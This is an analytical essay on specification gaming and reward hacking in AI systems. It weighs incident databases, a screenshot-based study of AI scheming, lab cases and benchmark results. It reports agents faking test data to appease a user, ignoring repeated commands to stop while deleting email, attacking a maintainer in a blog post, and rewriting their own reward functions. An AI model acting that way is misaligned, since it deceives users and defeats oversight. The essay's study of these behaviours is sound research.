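Generalization failure, the most common label, means roughly that a system did not cope with situations unlike those it had learned from. None of the labels in the table refers to a faulty objective. The page lists only the top five labels, so it gives no count for specification failures, but any single label outside the table can apply to at most 36 incidents as a known cause and 15 as a potential one.

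A low count would still be hard to interpret. To recognise specification gaming, an annotator needs to know both what the designers wanted and what the system was optimizing. The goal label covers only the designers' purpose, and none of the three fields records the score the system learned to maximize. News reports rarely mention that score either. From the outside, a recommender that has found a way to increase clicks may look like one with poor data, and an annotator who knew only the hospital software's results could reasonably have chosen "distributional bias". Some gaming cases are probably in the database under other labels.

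Annotators also spend little time on each incident. They need 20 to 30 minutes if they have to create new labels, and about 3 to 5 minutes if the right ones already exist. By comparison, Thompson's small circuit took years to investigate.

### Screenshots from users

People who use chatbots and coding agents often post screenshots when something goes wrong. In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, used these posts to build a record that doesn't depend on journalists.

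The researchers criticise existing databases for relying on news reports, which favour incidents that are novel or emotional, have a human story, or cause measurable harm such as a death. An agent quietly faking a test result has none of these features. Reports can also take days or months to reach a database, which is too slow for an emergency. The researchers found that the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of the incidents they identified.

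The researchers searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting deception or shock, and that included an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, then read the screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9, and they kept posts scoring at least 5.

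| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Left after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 698 |

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted. At that level a mundane explanation is less likely than misconduct, but the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor. A slightly stricter threshold would have left 182.

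The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first screening, which the researchers used to measure general discussion of the subject, rose only 1.7-fold, so a growing willingness to talk about AI misbehaviour doesn't seem to explain the whole increase. But the researchers don't know how many conversations took place, and several new coding agents came out during those five months. Even if agents became no worse, incidents could have risen because people used them much more or got better at posting convincing evidence.

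X has its own biases, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe. Its users include many technology professionals, so coding agents are probably over-represented and software in hospitals, schools and government under-represented. Many professionals can't post their employer's data. An incident appears on X only if a user notices the behaviour, knows it is unusual and finds it dramatic enough to share. Screenshots can also be fake, although the scoring rules are meant to exclude jokes and promotions.

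The study in effect relies on users, rather than journalists, to judge what is interesting. The one incident that scored 8 involved an agent that offered code to the widely used plotting library matplotlib. When the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Shambaugh knew what had happened and wrote about it, whereas a patient whose risk score was too low had no transcript to share and no reason to suspect anything.

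The number of unposted cases is probably very large. Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of the public coding sessions it examined. At that rate, fewer than 40,000 sessions would produce 698 cases, and people must have run far more than that in five months. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different things, but it suggests that very few users who encounter bad behaviour post about it in a form researchers can use.

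Also, not all 698 incidents should be counted as specification gaming. The study covers scheming, defined as covertly pursuing goals that differ from what users or developers want, and "scheming-related" behaviour, where an agent is misaligned or covert but not necessarily both. In one incident, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages and ignored repeated commands to stop. This was not specification gaming, because the agent was not satisfying anyone's instructions as written. Specification gaming can also happen openly, as it did with the CoastRunners boat.

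Some incidents fit both descriptions. One coding agent repeatedly said that it had fixed a fault in a dashboard, then made up data to make the repair appear to work, "so you'd stop being angry", as it told the user. The dashboard passed the check the user could see but was still broken. Shaffer Shane and colleagues do not say how many of their incidents are of this kind, and they could not always tell whether an agent was devious or had misunderstood its instructions.

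## What the cases share and where they differ

Osei points out that most known examples of specification gaming are chance observations, in which somebody found that a system had taken a shortcut and wrote it down. Nobody kept a matching list of systems that could have gamed their objectives but didn't. Comparing the cases can therefore suggest which features vivid examples tend to share, but not how often those features lead to gaming.

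| Case | Explicit reward | Free exploration | Easy repetition | Visibly absurd | Who noticed | Main record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners boat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | OpenAI researchers | Company post |
| Robot hand | No | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown | Company post |
| Atari games with a learned reward | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Researchers with a hidden score | Paper |
| Sims's falling creatures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sims | Paper, anecdote collection |
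| Krcah's somersaulting creatures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Krcah | Anecdote collection |
| Underground maps | Yes | Yes | Yes | To geologists | Seismic expert | Papers, anecdote collection |
| Thompson's chip (arguably gaming) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Thompson | Paper |
| Evolved radio | Yes | Yes | Yes | After tests | The experimenters | Paper |
| Box surfing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | OpenAI researchers | Paper |
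| Q\*bert bug | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Researchers | Paper, news |
| GenProg's deletions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Researchers who reread the repairs | Paper |
| Coding agents in tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | To engineers | Testers | Evaluation reports |
| Coding agents in customer use | Sometimes | Limited | Limited | Rarely | Users, log researchers | Screenshots, log study |
| Hospital risk score | Yes | No | No | No | Outside researchers | Journal article |
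| Facebook's feed | To staff only | Partly | Yes | Partly | Staff, publishers | Leaked documents |
| GPT-4o | No | In training | Yes | Yes | Users | News, company posts |

The boat, the two sets of creatures, box surfing, Q\*bert and GPT-4o all look absurd to almost anyone. In all six cases, the optimizer could explore freely and repeat its attempts easily. GPT-4o had no explicit reward, so a case can look absurd without one. The risk score became well known without looking absurd, but that took unusually good data.

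All six cases had free and repeated search, but this is limited evidence that such search makes exploits vivid. The robot hand, the Atari agents and GenProg had it too, and their exploits were mostly dull or hard to see, so free search alone isn't enough. Five of the six cases also come from laboratories, where researchers nearly always let their agents explore freely.

Most of the people who noticed the gaming had compared the score with a second source of information, such as video, a hidden game score, an oscilloscope or patients' health records. Dharna and colleagues describe a team that trained agents to fight battles in StarCraft II, saw the reward going up and thought training was on course. When the researchers looked at the behaviour, they found the agents were leaving the area in which they had control, after which the game's own, fairly competent AI took over and fought for them.

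In most of the laboratory cases, the people who noticed the exploit also ran the system and were free to publish. For the three company systems, the record depended on outside researchers, a leak or a public outcry. But researchers who are free to publish don't always do so. Of the 26 anecdotes in Dharna and colleagues' collection, 16 had not appeared in print before.

### Two claims in one explanation

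The explanation based on the four features combines two claims, that gaming is easier to see in simulation and that it happens more often there.

Gaming must occur, be noticed and be reported before it enters the record, and these features affect different steps. Free exploration mainly raises the chance that gaming occurs. Easy repetition also raises that chance, and it helps people notice and study exploits. An explicit reward mostly helps people notice gaming, although METR's results suggest that an agent that can read its scoring function may game it more. Absurdity helps people notice gaming and gives them a reason to tell others.

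Experiments by Roth and colleagues support the claim about search. In their text games, models used a planted solution file less often when it was harder to reach. In the easiest version, the instructions gave the file's location. In the hardest, the file was encrypted and placed among many decoys. A program recorded every use, so detection was the same in all versions.

In the earlier invented example, simulation produced 90 times as many recorded cases as deployment although gaming was equally common in both. The same ratio could arise if gaming were 6 times as common in simulation, 5 times as likely to be noticed and 3 times as likely to be recorded. Because the three factors multiply, their logarithms add:

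$$\ln 90 = \ln 6 + \ln 5 + \ln 3$$

By this measure, the difference in how often gaming occurs accounts for 40% of the gap and visibility for 60%, with 36% from noticing and 24% from recording. If gaming were equally common in both settings, simulation would still produce 15 times as many records. Nobody has measured the real factors, but an answer should take this form, which allows more than one explanation to be right.

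### Three rival explanations

**Simulators contain more exploitable errors.** A simulator includes only what its programmers thought of, and each simplification is a possible loophole. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned the video game Doom inside a neural network's imitation of it. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting fireballs and even put out fireballs that were forming, though these tricks don't work in the real game.

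Experimental evidence also suggests that removing loopholes reduces gaming. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests language models that use software tools, and *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports that hardening its environment cut exploits by 87.7%. That would reduce a 10% rate of gaming to about 1.2%. If deployed systems were similarly hardened, gaming in them would be rare.

But that experiment compares tighter software with looser software, and deployed software is not always tight. Roth and colleagues argue that real agents work from vague instructions among many tools and files, any of which may offer a shortcut. Automated judges also have faults. *Every Model Cheats* cites a "null model", a program that makes no real attempt at the questions, which scored 86.5% on a popular test by exploiting how a language model judged the answers. And many of the famous cases, including the boat,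 the falling creatures and the radio, involve no simulator error.

**Deployed optimizers search less hard.** In this explanation, free exploration and easy repetition, which make up half of the original one, cause gaming as well as make it easier to see. It fits the risk score well, since that model learned from old records without trying anything out. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as normal technology* describes the prediction tools that institutions use for high-stakes decisions as mostly simple regression models, which fit a formula to past data. Such a tool can have a badly chosen target, but it won't discover the equivalent of box surfing.

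The explanation is weaker for systems that search before release. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues distinguish gaming that a model learns in training from gaming that it does in use, and note that the first often leads to the second. GPT-4o, for example, seems to have learned its flattery in training. On Facebook, publishers and political parties did much of the searching themselves.

**Lists and databases count different things.** On this view, many field cases are already recorded under other names. A health researcher calls one "label bias", a platform's critics call another "engagement bait", and an annotator working only from news reports files a third under "distributional bias". Changing the rule for what counts would narrow the gap even if nobody found new cases.

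This is clearly part of the answer, because the choice of rule changed the count for just three company systems from one to three. But relabelling can't add cases that a database never recorded, such as most of the incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found in users' posts.

### What each account predicts

The accounts overlap, but they make different predictions about three kinds of system.

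| Account | Coding agents | Evolved hardware | Audited deployed systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming in use is hard to see | Customers' logs contain many unreported cases | Gaming occurs, but takes longer to diagnose | Audits find gaming that users missed |
| Simulators contain more errors | Closing loopholes sharply reduces gaming | Little gaming, because the physics is real | Audits find little |
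| Deployed optimizers search less | More attempts and effort produce more gaming | As much gaming as in a simulator, if search is as free | Audits find bad targets but few discovered exploits |
| Records use different categories | Cases appear as "bugs" or "overselling" | People disagree about which circuits count | Audits find problems that already have another name |

Evidence from coding agents supports all four to some degree. Transluce found unreported misconduct in customers' logs, though at a much lower rate than in tests with planted loopholes. Hardening worked in one benchmark. More reasoning effort increased gaming, but the effect was clear in only half of the models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared. Transluce also counted as "overselling" cases that a list of gaming examples might have included.

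Gaming by coding agents can be hard to see even when a computer logs the run. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 test runs and found reward hacking in 314 (69%). But for almost none of the attempts were the ordinary records enough to tell whether the trick had reached the score calculation. For example, a log may show that an agent edited a file but not whether the scoring program read it.

The exploits are also becoming less absurd. *SpecBench* (2026) has agents build whole programs of 1,500 to 110,000 lines, up to the core of an operating system. The agents can see one set of tests, and researchers hold back another to check whether the program works. Gaming in this benchmark comes from poor architecture, such as features built in isolation, rather than from tampering with tests. Most customers would see such a program as ordinary bad engineering, and they would have no held-back tests to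 run.

Evolved hardware is the hardest case to explain if gaming comes from simulator errors. Layzell's circuits gamed their score without a simulator, and it took careful testing to find out how. Both the visibility account and the search account predicted this, because the search was as free as in a simulator but its results were harder to inspect. The argument over whether Thompson's chip counts as gaming also fits the account based on categories.

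Dharna and colleagues describe a more recent example on costly equipment. A learned controller kept the plasma in a real fusion reactor stable for two seconds, which delighted the physicists. But it relied partly on magnetic coils meant for a different purpose, and this put mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to use the strategy again, so the team retrained the controller without those coils. The exploit was subtle, but the reactor's owners noticed it because they knew what each coil was for and had to pay for any damage. Few users of a hospital score or a social media feed have both that knowledge and that motive.

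The risk score is the best-documented case among audited deployed systems, but it doesn't help much in choosing between the accounts. Its fault went unnoticed for years, as the visibility account predicts. The model had not discovered an exploit, which fits the search account, and specialists already had a name for the fault. Only the prediction that audits find little looks wrong, and a single audit of a tool that researchers had chosen to examine is weak evidence against it. A better test would audit several deployed systems that do search freely, such as recommenders, using a measure of success that their owners had not trained them on.

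### How much does silence prove?

Finding no field cases is good evidence that deployed systems seldom game their objectives only if widespread gaming would have produced many records.

In the earlier example, 1,000 deployed systems with a 10% rate of gaming produced only 0.1 expected records. If the systems are independent, the chance of finding no record at all is

$$P(\text{no records}) = (1 - 0.10 \times 0.05 \times 0.02)^{1000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$$

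If no system gamed its objective, the chance would be 1. Silence is therefore almost as likely with widespread gaming as with none. Someone who began by giving the two possibilities equal odds should lower the probability of widespread gaming from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.90}{0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 47.5\%$$

The table shows how this changes when people become better at noticing and recording cases.

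| Chance of noticing | Chance of recording | Expected records | Chance of no records | A 50% belief in widespread gaming falls to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 90% | 47.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 1 | 37% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 10 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

At the detection rate in the bottom row, silence would be nearly conclusive. But the calculation assumes that systems fail independently and that their failures are discovered independently, which is often untrue. If 1,000 hospitals use the same faulty product, and there is only one chance overall for the fault to be noticed (probability 0.5) and then recorded (probability 0.2), the probability of silence is again 90%.

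Auditing systems is far more efficient than waiting for reports. Suppose that investigators choose 30 deployed systems at random, detect gaming in 90% of the systems where it occurs, and publish whatever they find. If 10% of systems game their objectives, the chance of finding no gaming is 0.91³⁰, or about 6%. Finding none in 30 audits would therefore be much stronger evidence that gaming is uncommon than a lack of reports about 1,000 systems that nobody had examined.

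A positive finding, by contrast, can be strong evidence about how common gaming is. With the detection in the top row, 1,000 systems have about a 9.5% chance of producing at least one record if 10% of them game, and a 0.1% chance if 0.1% do. A single genuine record would then favour the higher rate by about 95 to 1. This is less helpful in practice, because nobody knows how many deployed systems the few well-documented field cases were drawn from. Three records would be alarming if they came from a thousand systems but might mean very little if they came from ten million.

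Examples of gaming that is hard to detect are difficult to collect. In 2019, SoerenMind asked an online forum, *What are some good examples of gaming that is hard to detect?* The only formal answer came from SoerenMind, who suggested an agent whose behaviour looks good to people but isn't, and later withdrew the suggestion. The lack of other answers is little reason to think such gaming doesn't exist, since the question asked for examples people were unlikely to have seen.

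### Do simulated examples generalize?

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic published review of this question. It rated 19 studies of language models on several criteria, including external validity, meaning how well the findings carry over to real use. No study earned the top rating. The review graded the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the behaviour.

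That grade rests on Palisade's chess experiment and a study that trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. After this training, some models rewrote their own reward function in under 1% of trials. Uuk and colleagues accept that models can do such things, but consider it unsettled whether they would without the special training or prompting. They add that a stricter scorer would have called the evidence speculative, while a more generous one would have left the grade unchanged.

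This is a fair criticism of those two experiments, but newer evidence partly addresses it. The review covers models released up to mid-2025 and mostly leaves out blog posts, which is where METR published its results. Its 19 studies date from 2024 and 2025, before nearly all the evidence of gaming from customers' logs and screenshots. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe their incidents as proof that several behaviours previously seen mainly in experiments also occur in real-world use. Their method can show that a behaviour exists, but not how common it is.

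A particular exploit often does not generalize. The Doom agent's fireball trick would fail in the real game, and box surfing would fail on a real floor. The underlying cause generalizes much better, because a score that leaves something out can mislead an optimizer anywhere. Different optimizers also find similar exploits. Years after artificial evolution produced the six-legged robot that walked on its elbows, researchers removed a rule that ended each trial when a simulated humanoid fell over. According to Dharna and colleagues, a reinforcement learning method then taught the humanoid to drop to the ground and propel itself on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the floor.

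Rates of gaming generalize least across settings. Roth and colleagues found that a model's tendency to game in one setting did not predict what it would do in another, even between planted bugs in different games. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that testers have to put agents in realistic situations where they have real opportunities to misbehave. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) adds that testers should read how an agent reached its score, because an agent can do well on a benchmark while bypassing a security policy or failing to ask the user for confirmation. Both recommendations are sensible, though an agent that recognizes a test may still behave better in it than in actual use.

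Developers can usually test a system before release, as *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* observes, so the exploits that reach users are often the less obvious ones. Simulated examples may therefore be useful for understanding why deployed systems game their objectives but give a poor idea of what that gaming looks like.
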